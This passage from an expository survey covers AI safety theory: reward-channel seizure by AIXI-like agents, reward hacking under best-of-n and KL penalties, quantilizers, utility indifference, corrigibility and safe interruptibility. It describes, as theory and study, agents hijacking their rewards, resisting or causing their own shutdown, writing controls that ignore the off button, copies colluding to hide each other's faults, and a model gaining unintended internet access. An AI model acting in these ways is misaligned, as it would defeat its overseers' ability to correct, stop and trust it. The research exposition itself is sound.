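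Leike and Hutter regard their bad computers as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. The random-oracle model is a reason for caution, because its early counterexamples were also contrived and cryptographers later found natural ones.

### Seizing the reward channel

AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, whatever produces that reward. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau (2011) made the argument more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

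"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" adds a "delusion box" to the environment, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change its own percepts. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 forever is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box when P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at a lower P. This threshold is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5, and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9.

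Ring and Orseau also expected agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations, and agents that try to predict their observations, to rely on the box. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on it, because such an agent learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case where the rewritten agent always receives a reward of 0, the ideal reward-maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

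Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", not as theorems. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box a high probability. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* omits this condition when it cites the results for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". The condition matters because Leike and Hutter's construction gives AIXI a dogmatic prior that can keep it away from the box. If π is a policy that never touches the box, AIXI will stay away as long as the expected reward from following π stays above ε. The prediction that AIXI seizes its reward therefore depends on the prior, as do the theorems about its performance.

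*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what an agent can learn about its goal. Suppose a screen displays a number for how satisfied the designers are, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesize that reward depends on the designers' satisfaction or that it depends on what the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence until someone makes the camera see a different number. The agent could test them by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. The reward would go up, which supports the camera hypothesis. No observation could refute the camera hypothesis, because the reward is always whatever the camera reads.

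The step from this point to disaster needs six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
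5. If nobody can rule out an achievement on theoretical grounds, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

These assumptions are judgements about future systems, not mathematical conditions. Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, gives odds for each that are meant to lean towards optimism. It puts a 40% chance on assumption 2 failing for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem, but only a 5% chance on assumption 6 failing for at least 1% of them. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that assumption 5 does not hold for a system with only a few simple actions, though internet access could give it many more.

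Critics object that a trained agent need not be trying to get reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must learn from the score what counts as success and then pursue it, which Cohen considers deliberate reward optimization. The critics respond that a player can learn the rules from the score without wanting a score obtained by cheating.

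The example shows that some tasks require an agent to treat reward as evidence. But a language model in ordinary use receives no reward signal, and its weights stay fixed. Cohen's argument therefore applies most directly to systems that keep learning from reward after deployment. It cannot show what motives training has left in other networks. Developers have seen reward hacking in trained models, and a later chapter compares those cases with the theory.

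### Assumptions that real machines break

AIXI needs unlimited computation because ξ covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce another percept. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, a program that kept the formula's general structure. It replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next percept from a limited number of recent actions and percepts, and it still gave simpler trees more weight. It sampled possible futures instead of averaging over all of them, concentrating on actions that had done well in earlier samples. MC-AIXI learned noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. AIXI's guarantees about all computable environments do not apply to MC-AIXI, because context trees cannot represent most of those environments. Today's leading models are even further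 from AIXI, since nobody derived their training from its formula.

The theorems also assume that the true environment is in the prior, a condition called realizability. AIXI's predictions still have a guarantee when this assumption fails. If a program in the prior has a weight of 2^(−100), AIXI's predictions lose at most 100 bits more than that program's over all time, where losing a bit means giving half as much probability to what happened. This holds even if the program only roughly approximates the world. *Embedded Agency* reports no comparable result for AIXI's actions, because the known optimality results all assume realizability. Without realizability, AIXI's probabilities may also swing back and forth forever.

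Realizability is especially hard to satisfy when an agent is part of the world. An accurate model of that world must include both the agent and the model itself, but an agent cannot store a complete copy of itself as one of its own parts. AIXI avoids this problem only by being larger than anything it models. *Embedded Agency* argues that real agents face problems AIXI never has to solve, so an approximation of AIXI that was fast enough to run would not solve them either.

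Learning by trial and error also requires mistakes to be recoverable. Imagine a world where an agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it pulls the left lever first, and 0 forever if it pulls the right one first. In a second world, the levers are swapped. An agent that knew which world it was in would always get 1. An agent that has to learn can't match this in both worlds, because it can find out which world it is in only by pulling a lever, and its first pull fixes its rewards forever. So, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges, no universal agent can approach the performance of a fully informed one in every environment. Leike and Hutter note that learning does succeed in a class of environments where every state stays reachable, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. They also describe a variant of AIXI with forced exploration, which overcomes bad priors in the long run but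 has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This would be unacceptable in an AI system that can delete a company's data or operate machinery.

The formula builds in a boundary between agent and environment. Actions enter ξ from outside, and every later max stands for a choice that AIXI will make by the same rule. If pulling a lever damages the computer that runs the agent, those later choices will not happen as planned. The prior includes a program in which AIXI's later actions have no effect, which partly represents such damage. But AIXI may see no evidence for that program until the damage has happened.

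Security proofs use the same kind of boundary, and Manger's attack on OAEP used an output outside it, the reason a ciphertext was rejected. An AI agent and its environment can also affect each other in ways that aren't listed. A model's weights are a file on a computer, so anyone with access to that computer can change them, and possibly the model can too. The list of permitted actions can also be wrong. In 2026 a research model gained internet access it was not meant to have, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains and monitors its models.

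Bluetooth manufacturers could close their gap by checking one equation. No similar check exists for an agent's boundary, because nobody can list in advance every way a computer and its surroundings can affect each other.

### Putting the agent inside

Removing the boundary between agent and environment creates difficulties even for an agent with plenty of computing time. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The agent looks for a proof of a statement S: "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

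S has a proof, even though it seems that none could exist. If S is provable, then given enough time the agent finds a proof and takes the five, so the first half of S is true. The second half is then true as well, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always holds. The agent can work through this reasoning itself, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement with that property is provable. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

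AIXI cannot have this problem, because none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Trained networks do not choose by searching for proofs, so the example does not predict how they will behave. But it does mean that theorists cannot simply remove the boundary between agent and environment and keep the rest of the decision procedure.

Researchers have proposed several versions of AIXI that remove or weaken the boundary between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, from 2015, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. This lets an agent reason about worlds containing equally powerful agents. A computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but there is no limit on how long that takes. An earlier proposal by Orseau and Ring treats the agent as only a collection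 of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this proposal captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter also analysed joint AIXI, which makes the most obvious change by predicting actions and percepts together as a single sequence. It can fail even in a trivial environment that copies each action back as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, its model gives the correct percepts a probability that falls towards zero. Adjusting the model's probabilities so that they always sum to 1 lets it learn this and every other deterministic environment, but whether this also works for random environments is an open question. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

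*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction further. Its agents have a prior over whole universes, each containing the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a prior that includes the true universe even when that universe contains other agents of the same kind. With this prior, the agents' predictions converge to the truth.

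Self-prediction changes how these agents behave. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent outside its environment treats the other copy's choice as fixed and defects. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it has reason to cooperate.

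Meulemans and colleagues suggest their agents as a theoretical model of current AI systems built on large pretrained networks, which also predict actions and observations together. Their agents resemble these systems more closely than AIXI does, but training does not give a network exact Bayesian updating or a prior that is sure to contain the true universe. Cooperation between copies can also be unwelcome. If a developer assigns two copies of a model to check each other's work, the same reasoning could lead each to overlook the other's faults.

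## Quantilizers: limiting how hard an agent optimizes

AIXI always takes the option that looks best by its own measure, including options its designers never thought of. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better options. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's theorem limits the harm from such omissions in an agent's goal, even if nobody finds them, and it applies to a method that developers already use with language models.

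### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a number q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution P over actions, which is often meant to imitate a human. It ranks the actions by expected utility and, starting from the best, keeps actions until their probabilities under P add up to q. It then draws one of these at random, and each action's chance of being drawn is its probability under P divided by q.

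Suppose human traders choose strategy A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, and U ranks D highest, followed by C, B and A. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps D and C. It chooses D 25% of the time and C 75%, so both become five times as likely as before. With q = 0.1, it keeps D's 5% and only 5 of C's 15 percentage points, so it chooses each half the time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that also covers ties at the cut-off. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

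No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. Let c(a) be the true cost of action a, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution P. If P leads to a catastrophe once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

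The quantilizer's bound holds for any utility function U, even one that ranks the catastrophe first, whereas the robot at the railway line was safe only if its utility function was the one its designers wrote down. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely, and that action were the only costly one, the agent would exceed the bound. Any agent that meets the bound for every possible cost must therefore respect the same cap as the quantilizer, which gets the most expected utility the cap allows. The blog post *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with arguing that quantilizers give the best guarantee of this kind.

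The bound is useful only for harms that are rare under P. If traders make a costly mistake 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might make it every time. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that people writing a reward function will account for the failures they often commit themselves, though they may forget others. Quantilizers also lose performance, because a brilliant strategy that humans would choose once in a billion times stays very unlikely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limiting optimization in this way to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

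### Sequences of actions

Suppose a human trader sells heavily on one day in ten, at random, and ten such days in a row would crash the market. Over ten days, the human causes a crash with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day, using a U that ranks heavy selling highest, sells heavily every day and is certain to cause a crash. Heavy selling is only ten times as likely on each day, but these factors multiply, so over T steps an outcome can become (1/q)^T times as likely, which here is ten billion.

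A quantilizer that ranks whole ten-day plans keeps the ratio at 10, so the probability of a crash stays below one in a hundred million, but it has to evaluate each plan in advance. Similarly, quantilizing every token of a 500-token response allows a ratio of more than 10²² even with q = 0.9, so a text quantilizer has to select among whole responses.

If the harm done each day depends only on that day's action, the harms add up instead, and daily quantilizing keeps the total within 1/q times the human's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to sequential decisions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. A market crash violates the assumption because the harm comes from the combined actions of several days.

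Repeated use matters even when every decision is separate. With a one-in-ten-thousand risk per use, a million uses would lead to about 100 catastrophes.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, and a reward model, a second network trained to score responses, selects the one with the highest score. A response with probability p can win only if it appears among the n samples, which has probability at most n × p. Best-of-n therefore obeys the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when no two distinct responses have the same score, best-of-n returns a response y with probability exactly F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

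The theorem fits a real system unusually well here. The network only supplies samples, and a few lines of ordinary code rank them and choose one, so nobody has to find a utility function in the network's weights.

The bound does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, in which responses score well without being good. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question and measured how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one case the reward model ranked a long, well-structured wrong answer first out of a thousand.

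These results are consistent with the theorem. At n = 512, the bound puts no limit on any error that the model makes more than once in 512 answers, and a small model gets hard questions wrong far more often than that.

The bound also helps explain the decline. Applied to the reward model's squared error, it lets best-of-n multiply the average by up to n, so the typical error can grow by a factor of √n. A reward model that is usually off by 0.05 could be off by 1 at n = 400. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n is large enough. They also prove that every selection method can lose some quality to an inaccurate reward model, and that this loss is larger when the base model rarely produces the desired responses.

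Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In their experiments, they sampled 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts from a model with 1.4 billion weights. A larger reward model supplied the "true" scores, and small reward models trained on its preferences, some with 25% of the labels flipped, selected the responses. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell. Because there is at most one peak, developers with a sample of true scores can find the best n and stop there.

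Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for unusual responses. To detect these, they train a network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then measure where its predictions fail. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was highest, at 22.1%, when they ignored the reward model and stayed close to the base distribution by choosing the least unusual answer.

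### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, so no outside code caps how much likelier a response can become. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which for a trained policy π is:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio that a quantilizer caps, measured in nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never has a KL above ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But limiting KL does not cap the ratio in the same way, because the average can be small while a few ratios are enormous. A policy with the same 4.6 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 38%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.01%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatic checkers, concludes that a KL limit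 guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the limit and the reference model's own rate of hacking are both small.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how bad this can get when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1.

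1. Rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% adds more than 10 to its average reward, at a KL of about 0.15 nats.
2. Rewards above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, at a KL of about 0.0003 nats.
3. Going further out makes the KL as small as one likes for the same gain. Larger gains are possible in the same way.

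If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model and true utility has no such tail, the policy can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

A quantilizer could not do this, since the second step multiplies some probabilities by ten trillion. But heavy tails also affect quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of outputs above a reward threshold returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q selects outputs this way. Its bound would still hold, but optimizing would not raise its average utility.

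Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text and text from a chat model, and mostly found light tails. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would be 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so extreme scores may still exist.

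Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty makes utility grow without limit. Earlier experiments had found that utility eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of utility, because features that wrongly raise a response's reward may also make the response worse.

KL penalties have some value. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty than without one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width M, training can increase the average error by at most M × √(KL/2). At 0.08 nats this bound is a fifth of the range, but at 2 nats it is the whole range, so it rules nothing out.

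The penalty works best with a grader that only accepts or rejects. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ideal solution then raises the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so hacks make up the same share of accepted answers as in the reference model. If the grader accepts a quarter of the reference model's answers, that factor is at most 4, as with a quantilizer at q = 0.25. Actual training adjusts one set of weights for many prompts at once, which can raise or lower the share of hacks.

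Another option is to change the penalty. In experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that true reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but tracked the proxy more steadily under higher-order Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large probability ratios. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it caps that ratio, as a quantilizer does.

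### When the base distribution is itself learned

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. In practice, the base distribution is a network trained to predict human text, and its distribution differs from that of the humans who wrote the text.

Suppose a network trained to imitate humans gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action no human demonstrator would ever take. This adds only 0.001 nats per prediction to its training loss, so there is little pressure to correct it. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action 10% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding result for KL divergence, that the humans and the policy can both be close to the imitator while the policy is infinitely far from the humans.

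Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that, like AIXI, considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight.

1. Take any program that predicts the humans well, and add the instruction to start maximizing reward once some event E occurs, where E has never happened before.
2. The original and the modified program have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
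3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. When E occurs, an agent can switch to maximizing reward at a total KL that depends on Δ, however long it then continues.

No human would behave this way, but if Δ were 20, the imitator would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in ten thousand. More training data helps very slowly, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and the simplest event yet to happen remains fairly easy to describe.

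No trained network is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. A policy trained from the language model Mixtral-8x7B played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The policy learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, and continuing the pattern added almost none. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

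A KL of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a shy student with repeated silence, so the policy probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the model's. The experiment shows a policy exploiting a simple pattern that the imitator failed to rule out, but not that seizing control of the reward would be equally simple for a network.

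Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking a human for help. If the true description of the humans is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans would, so a ratio cap or KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the humans. This guarantee requires realizability, as AIXI's theorems do, and nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

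Imitation without further optimization looks much safer. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that gained it would be easy to tell apart from a human. This argument concerns an imitator's ordinary outputs, but a quantilizer or a reinforcement learner selects from the rare ones. An imitator can be badly wrong about those and still predict humans well on average.

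The quantilizer theorem therefore depends on the base distribution much as Alice's encryption scheme depends on G. If a quantilizer causes a catastrophe with probability x, the base distribution must cause one with probability at least q × x. For best-of-n, developers can make sure the selection code is correct, but they also need the rare outcomes of the learned base distribution to be safe. To be 95% confident that catastrophes occur less than once in a million responses, they would need about three million samples without one and a reliable way to recognize a catastrophe. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of situations they had sampled.

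## Utility indifference: removing the motive to resist shutdown

A quantilizer makes catastrophes less likely, but it doesn't help its operators stop one that has begun, so they still need to be able to switch the agent off. An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Utility indifference removes this reason by changing the agent's utility function.

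*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that valued its survival would neutralize the guard first, but one that valued its own destruction exactly as highly as success would have no reason to, so its plans would probably leave the guard alone. The method requires access to the AI's utility function, but not an understanding of what the function rewards.

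### Balancing the two outcomes

In the version for a shutdown button, the agent has a utility function U_N for normal running and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation f, which depends on the action a that the agent has taken beforehand:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

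Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, so f, the amount added if it shuts down, is 8. If the probability that the shutdown button is pressed is p, the robot's expected utility is (1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10. This is the same for every value of p, so the robot gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it.

If the robot estimates the compensation at 8.1, shutdown is worth 10.1, so the robot prefers it and will press the button itself if it can. At 7.9, shutdown is worth 9.9, and the robot will stop anyone from pressing the button. When the robot loses nothing by influencing the button, the guarantee holds only if the estimate is exact, because any error gives the robot a reason to cause or prevent shutdown.

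The robot can tolerate some error if interfering with the button also lowers its utility. Interfering gains it the size of the error multiplied by the change in p, the probability of a press. With an error of 0.1 and a press that is 50% likely, the most it can gain is 0.05, so it leaves the button alone if interfering would lose it more than that. With an error of 1, it could gain 0.5. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) similarly notes in a footnote that a roughly correct value may be enough while manipulation is difficult, but that the value has to become more accurate as manipulation gets easier. Manipulation would presumably be easier for a more capable agent.

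A mistaken estimate makes the robot prefer one outcome only if the value it uses to calculate its compensation differs from the value it uses to choose. If it wrongly expects 12 from carrying on but uses that figure for both, f is 10 and the two outcomes still match. An idealized agent has one set of expectations for both purposes, but nothing ensures that two such estimates in a trained network agree.

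The compensation also has to be updated as the agent's circumstances change. Soares and colleagues note that an agent might start out indifferent, then win the lottery and gain a new reason to stay on. It also matters which expected utility the compensation is based on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that uses the utility the agent expects once it has reached a state where the button can be pressed. If a robot expects a utility of 6 there and 10 on a route that avoids the button, compensation of 6 makes it indifferent to the press, but it still takes the route that avoids the button.

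### Five requirements and two failures

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. They studied the shutdown button as a small model of this larger problem. In paraphrase, they wanted a utility function that leads an agent to:

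1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. do nothing to prevent a press;
3. do nothing to cause a press;
4. build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" rejects adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that still stood to gain from deceiving people would look for ways to do it that the penalty didn't cover.

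Utility indifference meets the first requirement, since the agent provably will not accept any loss of U_N, however small, to change the probability of a button press. But by the same theorem, it will not accept any loss to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write. If the extra time lowers U_N at all, the agent will write software that does not obey the button.

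- With obedient software, the agent expects 9.99 from normal running and 2 from a shutdown. The compensation is 7.99, so both outcomes are worth 9.99.
- With software that ignores the button, it expects 10 from normal running and −1,000 from a shutdown in which the machines keep going. The compensation is 1,010, so both outcomes are worth 10.

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. However badly U_S rates the result, the compensation cancels it.

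The agent can also have a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time. If it could not reach the button, it might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

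Both failures occur in an agent that calculates everything exactly, so they would remain even if a trained network matched the theorem's description. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder because it comes from the balancing itself. They wrote that a version by Armstrong avoids the machinery problem but makes the agent act as though it had false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) addresses the related problem of agents that learn their values and might manipulate the learning.

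*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) returned to the five requirements, added a sixth, and proved that a particular agent meets all six under stated conditions. That agent is also a mathematical construction, as is the one in Nayebi's later corrigibility theorem, which the next chapter covers. Every version also needs somebody to write U_S correctly. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it released its machines at once, but dismantling the site safely could mean running for days after the shutdown button is pressed.

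### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies systems that learn by trial and error. Its theorems concern learning algorithms that people use in practice, so they are closer to trained networks than most results in this field.

The danger is that a learner treats interruptions as part of its task. In one of their examples, adapted here to a robot, working in a yard earns 1 per step and staying in a warehouse earns 0.9. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions, going to the yard is worth 2 and staying inside is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts the robot in the yard at least half the time, going there is worth less than 1.75, so a robot that learns from its actual rewards stays inside.

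Whether this happens depends on a detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made from the reward r, the next state s′ and a discount factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), using the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), using the next action actually taken

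If an operator overrides the next action, Sarsa includes the override in its estimate and learns that the yard is worth less. Q-learning's estimate uses the best available action instead, so the override doesn't change it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it can be made so if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the operator's override.

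The proof requires a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action. To allow this exploration, the probability that an interruption takes effect must start below 1 and rise slowly towards it. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but this agent is not AIXI, whose performance depends too heavily on its prior.

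They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly uses such methods. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks in a small warehouse where one tile had a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent could take a detour to press a button that disabled the tile. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) report that in these tests Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. The experiment fits the theorem only loosely, because the tile held the agent in place and the theorem is about overriding the agent's actions.

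The theorem also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model can infer from its instructions that a shutdown would leave a task unfinished, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

### No preference about when to stop

The problem with 8.1 and 7.9 also arises outside Armstrong's construction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference.

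Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem has little bearing on an agent that someone has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat what it has found on a walk and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent might take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm, which is the idea behind off-switch games. It might also care about complying, which would violate the theorem's assumption that it doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the button. The objection limits what we can predict about real systems from the theorem, but it doesn't show how to build an agent that complies.

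Thornley's own proposal drops a different assumption, that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that given any two options, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that theorems of this kind all assume this. Thornley suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

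Suppose an agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short run and 3 or 4 in a long one. It prefers 2 coins to 1 and 4 to 3, but has no preference between any short run and any long run. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign 1 coin and 2 coins in a short run the same utility as 3 coins in a long run, even though the agent prefers 2 coins to 1. If the agent were exactly indifferent between a short run and a long run, slightly improving one would make the agent prefer it, but here even adding a coin to the short run doesn't create a preference for it.

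Real decisions usually involve uncertainty about when a shutdown will come. Thornley proved that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent ignore how its actions change the probability of each length. Consider these two options:

- Leave the button alone. A short run, worth 4, and a long run, worth 10, are equally likely.
- Interfere. The cost of doing so lowers the values to 3 and 9, but the long run becomes 90% likely.

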